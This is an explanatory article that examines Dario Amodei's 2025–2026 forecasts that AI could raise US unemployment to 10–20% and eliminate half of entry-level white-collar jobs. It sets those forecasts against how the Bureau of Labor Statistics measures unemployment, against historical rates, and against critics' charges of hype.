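# Dario Amodei's forecasts of unemployment from AI, from May 2025 to Davos 2026

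## Background: what the forecasts measure

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic sells subscriptions to Claude and charges other companies to build the models into their own software. Amodei was previously vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In May 2025 he warned in an interview with the news outlet Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Predictions of mass unemployment from machines are old, and this one drew attention mainly because of who made it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, other heads of AI companies had voiced the same fear in private. Amodei voiced it publicly and gave figures, a week after Anthropic had released a new version of Claude. Sceptics have a reason to discount his forecast,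 since a claim that Claude will soon do a junior analyst's work also advertises Claude. Amodei raised that objection himself in the interview and asked sceptics to consider what follows if the warning is right.

### How the United States counts unemployment

The unemployment rate is a simple fraction:

unemployment rate = unemployed people ÷ labour force × 100

The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Retired people, parents at home and students who want no job count neither as unemployed nor as part of the labour force, so the unemployment rate is much lower than the share of people without work. *The Employment Situation — May 2025* (2025), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency for employment data, shows that the unemployment rate that month was 4.2%, while 40.3% of civilians aged 16 and over had no job.

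The numbers come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed, as the Bureau explains in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. They ask what each person did during one particular week, and the Bureau then sorts the answers by fixed rules. A person is unemployed if she had no work that week, took at least one active step to find some in the previous four weeks, and could have started a job. Sending an application is an active step. Reading job advertisements is not, and neither is attending a training course. (Workers waiting for an employer to call them back from a layoff count as unemployed even if they do not search.)

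Displacement, the loss of a person's work to a machine, differs from unemployment. A displaced paralegal who finds another job within days may never be counted as unemployed. A graduate who applies for a first job and finds none is counted, although no employer has dismissed anybody. These graduates matter for a forecast about entry-level work because a firm can shrink its junior staff just by not hiring. But they are counted only while they keep applying, so a graduate who gives up and enrols for another degree drops out of the unemployment figure.

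The rate also leaves out many people who want more work than they have. In May 2025, some 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, because they had not searched in the past four weeks or could not have started a job. They included 381,000 "discouraged workers", people who had looked within the past year but had stopped because they believed there was no job for them. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, even if it was only a few hours of tutoring. In May 2025, 4.6 million people worked part-time because their employer had cut their hours or because they could not find full-time work. A former analyst who now works full-time in a café for half the pay also counts as employed, and the Bureau's headline figures do not report such workers separately.

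The Bureau also publishes a broader measure, U-6, which adds involuntary part-time workers and people who want a job, are available and have looked in the past year but not in the past month. U-6 stood at 8.0% in January 2026, when the official rate was 4.3%, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Employment Situation* (2026). A figure of 10% would therefore be a rise of two points in U-6 but nearly six in the official rate. Amodei's figures are most naturally read as referring to the official rate, since that is what "unemployment" ordinarily means.

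Because people can leave the labour force, the unemployment rate sometimes falls while the job market weakens. The rate alone doesn't show whether those people retired or gave up looking for work. In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the rate fell. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to workers dropping out of the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000. The Bureau's release, *The Employment Situation — November 2026* (2026), reports that the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also fell that month, by 547,000, which makes it doubtful that those who left were discouraged job-seekers.

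### The rate in May 2025 and January 2026

Unemployment was almost the same when Amodei made his two best-known forecasts. The table compares the May 2025 figures with those in *The Employment Situation — January 2026* (2026), all as the Bureau first published them. The U-6 figure for May 2025 is calculated from the other numbers in that month's release.

| | May 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
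| Labour force | 170.5 million | 171.9 million |
| Unemployed | 7.2 million | 7.4 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Part-time, wanting full-time work | 4.6 million | 4.9 million |
| Wanting a job but not counted as unemployed | 6.0 million | 5.8 million |
| Broadest measure (U-6) | 7.8% | 8.0% |

*The Employment Situation — December 2025* (2026) revised the May 2025 rate from 4.2% to 4.3%. Updated seasonal adjustments had added 11,000 people to the unemployed, which moved the unrounded rate from 4.24% to 4.25%. Sampling error is much larger than this revision. The Bureau puts the chance at 90% that its monthly estimate is within about 300,000 people of a full count, or a little under 0.2 percentage points. When Amodei spoke at Davos on 20 January 2026, the latest published rate was 4.4%, for December, but differences of this size between single months carry little information.

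### What 10% and 20% have meant in the past

An unemployment rate of 10% is associated with severe recessions. Unemployment peaked at 10.8% in the recession of the early 1980s and at 10.0% in October 2009, after the financial crisis, according to the Bureau's review *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012). The rate had doubled in 22 months, from 5.0% in December 2007, and it did not fall below 8% until the autumn of 2012.

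The pandemic brought a higher and much shorter peak. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, then fell below 7% by the end of the year, largely because employers called back people they had laid off temporarily. Jobs lost to automation are less likely to come back when conditions improve, so 2009 is the closer comparison for a lasting rate of 10%.

US unemployment last reached 20% during the Great Depression. The Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession* (2009) gives annual rates of 3.2% for 1929, 24.9% for 1933, 14.3% for 1937 and 19.0% for 1938. Statisticians estimated these figures later, because the federal government had no monthly labour force survey until March 1940.

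The economist Michael Darby, in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, objected that the standard estimates for the Depression treat people employed on federal relief projects as unemployed. Counting them as workers lowers the rates for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 percentage points. The 1938 rate then falls to between 12% and 15%, and unemployment reaches 20% only in the worst years of the Depression rather than throughout the decade. The highest monthly rate in the Bureau's modern series, which begins in 1948, is 14.8%, in April 2020. About half of the range that Amodei gave in May 2025 is above that.

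### "Entry-level white-collar" is not an official category

The government publishes the unemployment rate every month, so anyone can check a forecast of it, but there is no such figure for checking the forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs. Federal agencies that publish data on occupations must use a common list, the Standard Occupational Classification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The list groups workers by the work they do and by their skills, education and training, according to the Bureau's *Overview of BLS Statistics by Occupation*. It does not generally separate junior from senior people in the same occupation. For example, it classifies both a first-year associate at a law firm and a partner with thirty years' experience as lawyers.

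"White-collar" is a loosely defined everyday term. Infoplease's *white-collar workers* applies it to people in nonmanual work, including managers, salaried professionals, office workers and sales staff, but adds that some people exclude professionals and managers. The narrower definition would leave out the junior lawyers and financial analysts often mentioned in discussions of AI.

Researchers who want a total for white-collar workers have to sort the official occupations themselves, and the result depends heavily on whose classification they use. The encyclopedia article *Employment, White Collar* sorts the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates for May 2005. It also reports a quite different division by Edward Wolff, who classed 15% of the workforce in 2000 as knowledge workers and 44% as data workers.

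Researchers could define "entry-level" by age, years of experience or the wording of job advertisements, and each definition would cover a different set of people. The unemployment rate of university graduates is an imperfect substitute because the Bureau's monthly release gives it only for people aged 25 and over, and most new graduates are younger. That rate was 2.6% in May 2025 and 2.9% in January 2026, well below the national rate. There is no official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, so any test of the forecast that they could be halved depends on the definition used.

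### Forecasts, ranges and scenarios

Numerical forecasts vary in how much they commit the speaker to. A point forecast names a single value, so its error is indisputable once the outcome is known. For instance, economists expected US employers to add 90,000 jobs in November 2026, but PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported a loss of 6,000. The forecast was wrong by 96,000.

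A range gives limits, as in "unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years". Here both the rate and the time horizon (the period within which the event is forecast to happen) are ranges, so 20% in the summer of 2026 and 10% in the spring of 2030 would both fit, though the economy would be very different in each case. If the forecaster also gives a probability, readers know how likely he thinks a result outside the limits is. Amodei gave no probability for the range that Axios reported.

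A scenario describes what could happen under stated assumptions and does not indicate how likely that is. Two weeks after Amodei spoke of 10% unemployment at Davos, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) published a scenario with the same figure. In it, US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, and house prices fall by about 30%. The Board uses the scenario to test whether 32 large banks could survive a severe recession, and says that its scenarios "are not forecasts".

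If someone says that unemployment *will* reach 10% by May 2030, and it has reached only 6% by then, the forecast was wrong. The same outcome wouldn't refute a claim that unemployment *could* reach 10%. That claim still implies a risk large enough to prepare for, which one can dispute on the evidence available now. A headline that replaces *could* with *will* therefore reports a different claim.

Amodei's statements on the subject, in order of date, are these:

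- May 2025: the interview with Axios, with its forecast of 10–20% unemployment.
- Autumn 2025: further public remarks in which he repeated that forecast.
- 20 January 2026: an interview at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. As a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026) has it, he described a possible future of 5–10% growth in GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, together with 10% unemployment.
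- 26 January 2026: an essay on why workers might not adapt in time.
- May to December 2026: later statements, with new arguments about the same job losses.

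## May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs and 10–20% unemployment

Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios spoke to Amodei, who was at his office in San Francisco, for an article published on Wednesday, 28 May 2025. It opened with his forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". The article gives these numbers, which made the interview famous, in the reporters' own words, so Amodei's exact wording is unknown.

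### Quotation and paraphrase

There is little reason to think that the paraphrase misrepresents him. Two weeks later an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that Amodei stood by his concerns about the economic effects of AI, "particularly on entry-level jobs", as Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, reports. But the details of a paraphrase are weak evidence of what a speaker meant. The words "in the next one to five years" come at the end of the Axios sentence, directly after the unemployment figure, so they may or may not apply to the lost jobs as well. It is also unclear whether the lost junior jobs are supposed to cause all of the unemployment or only part of it. (Whether half of these jobs would be enough to produce 10–20% is a matter of arithmetic, which the reporters did not attempt.)

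The 20% figure does appear in Amodei's own words. Axios quotes him describing a future in which cancer is cured, the budget is balanced, "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters call this a "very possible scenario". Amodei gave no date or probability for it. About 40% of people already had no job that month, so he presumably meant an unemployment rate of 20%, the top of the range in the paraphrase.

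Other quoted remarks are less guarded than the "could" of the opening sentence. In a passage about lawmakers, executives and workers, Amodei said, "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen," which goes further than describing a scenario. The interview supports both a cautious and a confident reading, and he seems to have moved between the two as he talked.

Other outlets then paraphrased Axios's paraphrase. On the same day, *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025) put the job losses "within five years", dropping the lower end of the time horizon, and presented them as the cause of the unemployment. In the caption to CNN's video clip *AI entrepreneur warns of potential future job losses*, AI could wipe out "all white collar entry level jobs". By August, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*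 (Lichtenberg, 2025) had him predicting the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, including senior ones, which would be a much larger loss than the one Axios reported.

### How the jobs would disappear

Axios also describes how better AI would lead to unemployment. With the stages about public and political inattention left out, the sequence runs as follows:

1. AI companies improve their large language models (the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT) until these match or beat people at more and more tasks.
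2. Companies that had used AI to help their employees begin to use it in place of employees.
3. Employers stop creating new posts and stop refilling the ones that people leave.
4. They replace the remaining staff with "agents", AI systems that carry out a whole piece of work without step-by-step instructions.

The first, third and fourth steps come from a passage on what "Amodei and others" fear. None of the passage is in quotation marks, so readers can't tell how much of it is Amodei's. In it, the government keeps quiet for fear of alarming workers or losing ground to China, and most Americans pay no attention until it is too late. The reporters expect employers to act "almost overnight" once they notice the savings.

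Amodei's own contribution is clearest at the second step. Anthropic's research showed that people were mainly using AI for augmentation, or help with work they still did themselves. The reporters write that companies will turn more and more to automation, where the AI does the work, and they quote Amodei's estimate that this will take "as little as a couple of years or less". His estimate is about how companies will use AI. Unemployment would come later, after employers had changed their hiring and then their staffing. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) applied the estimate to job losses, reporting that half of entry-level office jobs might go "in the next couple of years".

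The article also gives an estimate of Axios's own. After talking to scores of chief executives, the reporters expected AI agents to match human effectiveness in six months to several years. Companies would then switch from humans to AI at once, and tens of millions of jobs could disappear in a very short time. As early signs, the reporters list 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft (about 3% of its staff), 1,500 corporate jobs cut at Walmart, and 500 cut at the security company CrowdStrike. They quote only CrowdStrike as giving AI as a reason. Axios also disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could fill it. This is better evidence for the third step, though it comes from a single small employer.

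The argument depends most on the move from the second step to the third. Duffy noted that week, in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning*, that some researchers thought AI more likely to automate particular tasks than entire jobs. If AI does half of a junior analyst's work, a bank with a fixed amount of analysis to do needs half as many analysts, but a bank that can sell more analysis once it gets cheaper may keep them all. In the remarks Axios quotes, Amodei doesn't explain why most employers would resemble the first bank. The most common objection to the forecast was that new work replaces old.

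### Economic leverage and the token tax

Amodei was also worried about democracy. He told Axios that if AI does most of the valuable work, a large part of the population may find it difficult "to really contribute". He thinks democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". The reasoning seems to be that governments and employers have to take account of people whose work they need, because those people can strike and they pay taxes. People living on state payments could still vote, but they would have little to withhold. He made the same argument on CNN the next day, calling this arrangement a social contract and adding that losing it would make it harder to stop power from concentrating in a few hands.

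His first proposal was to warn people. Anthropic was already publishing an Economic Index, which shows how people in different occupations use Claude, and he hoped other AI companies would release similar data. He also expected taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies".

One form this could take was a "token tax". Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge business customers by the token. Whenever a company earned money from someone's use of a model, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government, to be "redistributed in some way". He did not say who would receive the money. An advantage of the tax is that it would raise more as AI did more of the work. But it would apply equally whether a firm used Claude to replace its paralegals or to help them.

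Axios adds that the tax "could raise trillions of dollars" if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects. At 3%, raising $1 trillion would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, more than the US economy produced in 2025. Raising trillions would therefore require either many years of collection or a vastly larger economy. The tax would yield far less in the first years of a wave of layoffs, when displaced workers would need the money most.

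### The CNN interview of 29 May

The following evening, Anderson Cooper recited the Axios figures to Amodei on CNN and asked how soon this might happen. According to the transcript (CNN, 2025), Amodei neither corrected nor repeated the figures, and he gave no date. Instead, he talked about the pace of improvement. He said AI models had been about as good as a smart high school student a couple of years earlier, and were now as good as a smart college student and starting to go beyond that.

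The comparison with a smart college student helps explain why the forecast singles out entry-level jobs. Firms recruit junior staff from among such students, so a model at that level competes first with new recruits. According to Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*, Amodei gave summarising a document, turning a set of sources into a report and writing computer code as the kind of work he meant. The comparison leaves out that firms hire graduates partly for what they will be able to do in five years, and that a graduate can be sent to a client or held responsible for a mistake.

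He also put a figure on the shift from helping people to replacing them, saying that about 60% of people used Anthropic's models for augmentation and 40% for automation, and that the automation share was growing. These figures describe how people use Claude, which is only loosely connected to employment. For example, a shopkeeper who has Claude write her advertisements from start to finish counts as automating, though she might never have paid anyone to write them.

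Amodei was much vaguer about the size of the effect than the Axios article had been, calling it "hard to estimate". He said people would adapt, as they had to earlier technologies, but perhaps not fast enough, so there might be "an adjustment period". That phrase suggests that unemployment would rise and later fall, whereas the Axios article does not specify how long a rate of 10–20% would last.

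Cooper then read a passage by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had written that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think. Amodei agreed with Altman that AI could make the economy grow much faster. Cooper broke in with the Axios scenario of 10% growth and 20% of people out of work, and Amodei replied, "That's exactly what I was getting to". This is the nearest he came on air to adopting the 20% figure himself, and he did not return to it. He then agreed with "all the positive potential" but thought Altman too optimistic about people's ability to adapt.

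He also said that things might turn out all right, and that if policymakers worried and acted, "then maybe we can prevent it". The forecast was conditional from the start, although the opening sentence of the Axios article contains no condition.

### The repetitions in autumn 2025

In September Amodei told the BBC that entry-level jobs in law, finance and consulting were at risk, according to The American Bazaar. Axios had already named these fields in May. On 17 September he discussed the forecast with VandeHei again, on stage at an Axios conference in Washington. He said that no one could be sure of the outcome, but that it was "likely enough to happen that we felt there was a need to warn" people, according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025).

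Amodei's phrase "likely enough" is weaker than it sounds, because it fits a probability of 10% as well as one of 80%. Even a 10% chance of 20% unemployment would justify a warning, just as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup* (Shibu, 2025) shortened the phrase to "likely", which most readers will take to mean more than an even chance.

Amodei also said that the change could come faster than he imagined, or slower, or that "something very different could happen" (Delouya, 2025, *AI CEO says technology 'moving very quickly,' could soon replace more jobs*). But he said that AI was replacing jobs already: "this is already happening". That claim could be checked at the time, unlike a forecast for 2030, and the evidence for it was thin. Delouya noted that US unemployment had just reached a three-year high, but that it was unclear whether AI had contributed.

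On 16 November he spoke to Cooper again, this time for CBS's weekly news programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* summarises his forecast as half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappearing and unemployment rising within five years, but doesn't say how far unemployment would rise. It quotes Amodei as saying that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine that there would not be "some significant job impact", which gives no number either. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) reports that he "stood by" the prediction of 10 to 20%, but the sentence it quotes is the one from Axios.

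The table sets out who supplied the numbers on each occasion. The September figures are a paraphrase by Windows Central, a technology site.

| 2025 | Unemployment | Time horizon | Amodei's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May, Axios interview | 10–20% (reporters) | One to five years (reporters) | "20% of people don't have jobs" |
| 29 May, CNN | 10–20% (Cooper) | One to five years (Cooper) | "hard to estimate" |
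| 17 September, Axios conference | "Double digits" (Windows Central) | One to five years (Windows Central) | "likely enough to happen" |
| 16 November, *60 Minutes* | A rise, no figure (CBS News) | Within five years (CBS News) | "Without intervention" |

The 10–20% range did not change, and Amodei did not correct it whenever an interviewer put it to him, but it was other people who stated the range. It is fair to call it his forecast, though he may have meant it as an indication of scale rather than as limits he had worked out, as an economist might.

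Each time Amodei repeats "the next five years", the deadline moves later. Counted from the Axios interview, the period ends in May 2030, and counted from *60 Minutes*, it ends in November 2030. Six months makes little difference, but if he renewed the forecast every year, it would never reach its deadline, so the fair date to judge it by is the first one, May 2030.

Amodei's view of the government's role changed most. In May he said he "wouldn't exclude" a tax on AI companies. By September he suspected that the government would "need to step in, especially during a period of transition, and provide for people". In December, at a New York Times conference, he presented job losses as a problem that the market alone could not solve, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* (2025). Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, disagreed, saying at the September conference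 that such proposals underestimate how resourceful people are when they lose a job.

The condition "without intervention" also makes the forecast harder to test. If Congress passed a large programme of wage subsidies and unemployment stayed at 5%, Amodei could reasonably say that the warning had worked. He could not use the condition to defend the forecast if unemployment stayed at 5% without any such intervention.

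### The charge of hype

Within two days of the Axios interview, critics were calling the forecast an advertisement. Allison Morrow, who writes CNN's business newsletter, asked readers to imagine the head of a soda company announcing that soda-making technology had become so good that it would ruin the global economy. People would assume he was lying or had lost touch with reality, she wrote, yet they listen when the head of a technology company talks this way. She wrote that the warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (a public service announcement). On television the next morning, CNN reporter Clare Duffy pointed out that Anthropic had just released a model that it said could work for seven hours with very little human help (CNN, 2025). She added that Amodei's advice to ordinary people, to learn to use AI, also sounded like an advertisement.

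Others thought he was promoting Anthropic's reputation more than its product. Tracey Follows, a futurist whom Duffy consulted, saw the forecast as partly sincere and partly insurance, because Anthropic could say it had warned everyone if unemployment did reach 20%. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suspected a bid for control. He said Amodei describes AI as so dangerous and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. In November, Reason similarly accused Amodei of favouring regulation because Anthropic can afford to comply with it and smaller competitors cannot.

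In *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh* (2025), the writer Alberto Romero responded to the forecast by arguing that if the producers of a technology believe it will take people's jobs, the proper response is "Then stop." Amodei had already answered this point on CNN. He said that six or seven American companies were building the technology, and that if Anthropic stopped, the rest would continue. If all of them stopped, he argued, China would win. This suggests that stopping would achieve little, but it does not address Romero's further demand that companies which expect to do damage should at least compensate for it. The token tax would partly meet that demand.

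Amodei gave several replies to the charge of salesmanship. He asked sceptics to suppose that he was right, and he pointed out that a tax on AI companies was against his own economic interest. In July he told a podcast that the idea that he wanted to control the industry was "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". In September he said that people who dismissed the forecast were judging it by "today's AI". *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Amodei denied the accusation of "safety theater" when Cooper raised it on *60 Minutes*. He told Cooper that some of what Anthropic said could already be verified and that the rest would depend on the future: "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can".

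None of this proves that Amodei is sincere. A 3% tax that every competitor also pays is a modest sacrifice, and a warning can be both honest and good for business. But his commercial interest is a poor guide to whether his forecast is true, because the optimists have commercial interests too. Huang, who sells the chips AI runs on, and Altman, who sells ChatGPT, both told the public that it would have plenty of work, and both gain if the public is relaxed about AI.

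Morrow also criticized Amodei for citing no research for the figure of one half. Amodei's replies do not address this criticism. He instead offered the comparison with a college student, the 60–40 split among Claude's users, and his experience of seeing AI improve quickly for more than a decade. These are reasons to expect that AI will be able to do much of the work of junior office staff. To forecast the loss of half of the jobs, he also needed an estimate of how many employers would replace staff with AI and how quickly, and he did not give one.

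## Davos, January 2026: fast growth alongside 10% unemployment

At Davos, Amodei gave a single figure for unemployment, 10%, and paired it with rapid economic growth. He discussed jobs three times on 20 January 2026: on a World Economic Forum panel, with the Wall Street Journal, and with Bloomberg. He gave the 10% figure in the Journal interview.

### The Wall Street Journal interview

Emma Tucker, the Journal's editor-in-chief, began by asking whether businesses and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI. Amodei said no. He expected the technology to do both great good and great harm, and used the economy as his example of the harm. Chiang's *Read With Me* reproduces a machine transcript in which Amodei says that the "signature of this technology" is a world with "very high GDP growth and potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". He said people expect high growth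 to bring "lots of jobs for everyone" because in the past it always had.

Amodei said that combining "five or 10% GDP growth" with "10% unemployment" was "not logically inconsistent at all", but that it had "just never happened" before.

Taken literally, this is a very weak claim, since 10% growth and 1% unemployment are not logically inconsistent either. Amodei gave no date or probability for the combination. His earlier sentence about the technology's "signature" commits him to more, but mainly on growth, since he put "potentially" before the unemployment. The 10% unemployment figure seems to illustrate what he meant by "very high". The growth figure is just as loose, since an economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% annual growth and in about seven at 10%.

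His example was software. Some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him they no longer wrote any code, and instead edited what Claude Opus 4.5, the company's newest model, wrote for them. Anthropic had also just released Claude Cowork, a version of its programming tool for other kinds of tasks, and Amodei said the company had built it in a week and a half, almost entirely with Opus. He expected software to become cheap, "maybe essentially free". Developers have always had to spread the cost of a program over many users, but soon it might cost a few cents to make an app for a single meeting.

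This example illustrates fast growth more clearly than unemployment, because a few engineers produce far more than before and the engineers he described all still had jobs. Amodei accepted that someone who does only 10% of the work remains employed, or can "take a level up", but he said that this would not last forever and that "whole jobs, whole careers" might eventually disappear. He didn't discuss how far demand for software would grow as its price fell. Cheap software creates some new work, such as an app for a single meeting, which nobody would previously have paid for, and engineers will get a share of that work for as long as the models need any help.

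He also expected "more jobs in the physical world" and fewer in knowledge work, because robotics was advancing more slowly than language models. He was unsure about jobs where customers value a human touch, and thought the market would show how much they value it. Growth in physical work should limit unemployment, at least in the long run. If every displaced paralegal became an electrician, the unemployment rate would not rise, but retraining takes years and many paralegals would not want to retrain.

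Tucker asked how a society might adapt to high growth and high unemployment. Amodei suggested three responses, and the first was to measure what is happening. The Anthropic Economic Index, then about a year old, tracked how the use of Claude was spreading across industries, US states and countries. He said any policy would be "blind" without such measurements. He called the Index a first step rather than a solution, which is fair because it doesn't track what happens to people whose work Claude now does.

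The second response was to help people adapt, either by using AI in their current jobs or by moving to other jobs, though Amodei could not say which ones. When a reader of the Journal asked about schools, he said "the uncomfortable truth" was that he wouldn't know what career to recommend. He wanted education to go back to building character and to be less "mercenary" about preparing pupils for particular jobs. This does little for a graduate who needs work this year, though it may be good advice for a ten-year-old.

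Amodei's third point was about redistribution. He did not see how displacement this large could happen without some role for government. He argued that there would be enough money, and that growth might even balance the budget by itself, so the difficulty would be "distributing it to the right people". He thought governments should worry less about discouraging growth, which is the usual objection to high taxes, and more about giving everyone a share of it. He did not mention the token tax he had suggested in May 2025, or any other specific tax.

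A woman in the audience then asked what AI companies owe to the countries and people they leave behind. Amodei described a "nightmare" in which about 10 million people, seven million of them in Silicon Valley, form an economy of their own that grows by perhaps 50% a year while the rest of the world falls behind. National growth figures would not show this gap. If such a group earned a tenth of a country's income, its 50% growth would raise GDP by 5% even if nobody else became richer.

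Amodei predicted that support for government action would become "bipartisan and universal" because everyone would recognize the need for it, "if not next year, the year after", which means by about January 2028. This was the only prediction in the interview with a deadline.

### The panel with Demis Hassabis

Before he spoke with Tucker, Amodei appeared on a panel called "The Day After AGI" with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated.

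She first asked how soon such AI would arrive. Amodei began with programming, saying that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. That period runs from July 2026 to January 2027. He was explaining how AI might speed up its own development, with models that write code and do research helping to build better models. He added that not every part of this loop could go faster, giving chipmaking and model training as examples. His estimate was about what a model could do, and he did not say at that point how many engineers would lose their jobs. By the reasoning he gave Tucker, engineers would stay employed if models did most of their work, but not if models did all of it.

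Minton Beddoes then turned to employment. She recalled his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone within one to five years, and objected that there had so far been no "discernible impact on the labour market". US unemployment had gone up, she said, but the studies that she had looked at and that The Economist had written about put this down to firms hiring too many people after the pandemic. If anything, companies were taking on staff to build AI. She asked Hassabis whether new jobs would replace the old ones, as economists have always argued. (Economists speak of the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round.)

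Hassabis thought that, probably for the next five years, some jobs would be disrupted and new, perhaps more meaningful ones would appear. But he expected AI to begin affecting junior jobs and internships during 2026, and he felt there were already signs of this at his own company, "maybe like a slowdown in hiring". He thought AI tools could more than make up for this. He said he would tell undergraduates to become extremely proficient with the tools, which are almost free and might prepare them for a profession better than an internship would.

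This is good advice for an individual student, who can follow it to get ahead of others. It is less convincing as an answer to a general slowdown in hiring, because a company with five junior posts will hire five people however skilled the applicants are. Hassabis would probably reply that skilled graduates can start companies or do work that did not exist before. He was optimistic only about the period before AGI, after which "we would be in uncharted territory".

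Other executives at Davos disagreed just as widely. Shontell (2026), in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout*, reports that the head of an Asian technology company expected jobs to fall steeply over the next few years and then rise steeply. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, thought the worry was overblown given the current job numbers. Bill McDermott, who runs the software company ServiceNow, had promised not to lay off any of its 30,000 employees. AI agents had taken over some work in his IT department, and the people who used to do it now managed the agents or had moved to other roles. ServiceNow is a counterexample to the idea that employers who automate work will dismiss the workers, but it is weaker evidence about new graduates, since a company can keep all its staff and still hire fewer beginners.

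Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether the job losses would take longer than he had thought. "No, I have about the same view," he answered, according to dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). He agreed that AI had not affected the labour market when he made the forecast, and said he had never claimed it had. In software, he said, "maybe we're starting to see just a little beginnings of it" now. This was more cautious than his statement to a Washington audience in September 2025 that AI was already replacing jobs.

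He saw the beginnings at Anthropic too. He said he could "look forward to a time" when the company would need "less and not more people", first at the junior level and then at the intermediate level, and that Anthropic was considering how to handle this sensibly. He was describing future hiring, not cuts already made. The remark is striking because Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold in 2025, and companies growing that fast normally need more people at every level. It also goes beyond his original forecast, which covered only entry-level jobs. But Anthropic has the earliest access to its own models and staff who know how to use them, so an insurance company, for example, is unlikely to follow quickly.

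On timing, Amodei said, "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that." He was counting from his original forecast, in the Axios interview nearly eight months earlier, so the range still ended in 2030. A minute later, he said that AI would overwhelm people's ability to adapt "somewhere between a year and five years", but did not say from when.

Amodei also noted that his forecasts seemed to conflict, since AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years but take up to five to eliminate half of junior office jobs. He answered that employers take time to replace people and that workers can move to other kinds of work. Some 80% of people once worked in farming, and as machines took over they moved to factories and later to offices. He feared that AI would improve too fast for this to happen again.

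Amodei suggested that he and Hassabis might disagree only about timelines, and he had a point. Amodei expected AI to overtake people early in the five years, so most of the job losses could come after AGI, a period for which Hassabis made no forecast. Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. He thought AI could soon automate programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but that natural science would take longer because someone has to run the experiments. If Hassabis is right about the pace, Amodei's argument gives little reason to expect the job losses by 2030.

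Amodei said he would prefer the slower timeline. Minton Beddoes replied, "Well, you could just slow down." He said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the pace would be up to him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. His argument leaves out the other American companies, of which he had counted six or seven in May 2025.

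### The Bloomberg interview

Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarises the 25-minute conversation with Bloomberg. Amodei again predicted very fast growth with high inequality, but this time he spoke of high unemployment or underemployment. Underemployed people work fewer hours than they want or in jobs well below their qualifications.

Including underemployment makes the forecast harder to check, because the official unemployment rate counts underemployed people as employed, and even the broader U-6 rate leaves out people whose full-time jobs are beneath their qualifications. AI could push a large number of graduates into worse jobs while the official rate stayed near 5%. That outcome would match Amodei's warning at Bloomberg, but not the 10% unemployment he mentioned to the Journal.

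He used the image of a rising "cognitive waterline" to explain why AI might differ from earlier technologies. Weavers replaced by a machine could move to other trades. He thinks AI is improving at most kinds of mental work at once, so a displaced paralegal who looks for work in insurance or accounting will find that AI has improved at those jobs too. This fits his expectation that physical jobs will increase, because they are still above the waterline.

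In the interview, Amodei also gave more detail about the delay he had mentioned on the panel. He estimated that AI could already do about ten times as much as the world's large companies were able to use. Such companies have tens of thousands of employees who are excellent at their jobs but have to learn to work with AI, which "can take years". The delay gives workers time to adjust, but it should also slow economic growth, since a model adds nothing to a company's output until someone there uses it.

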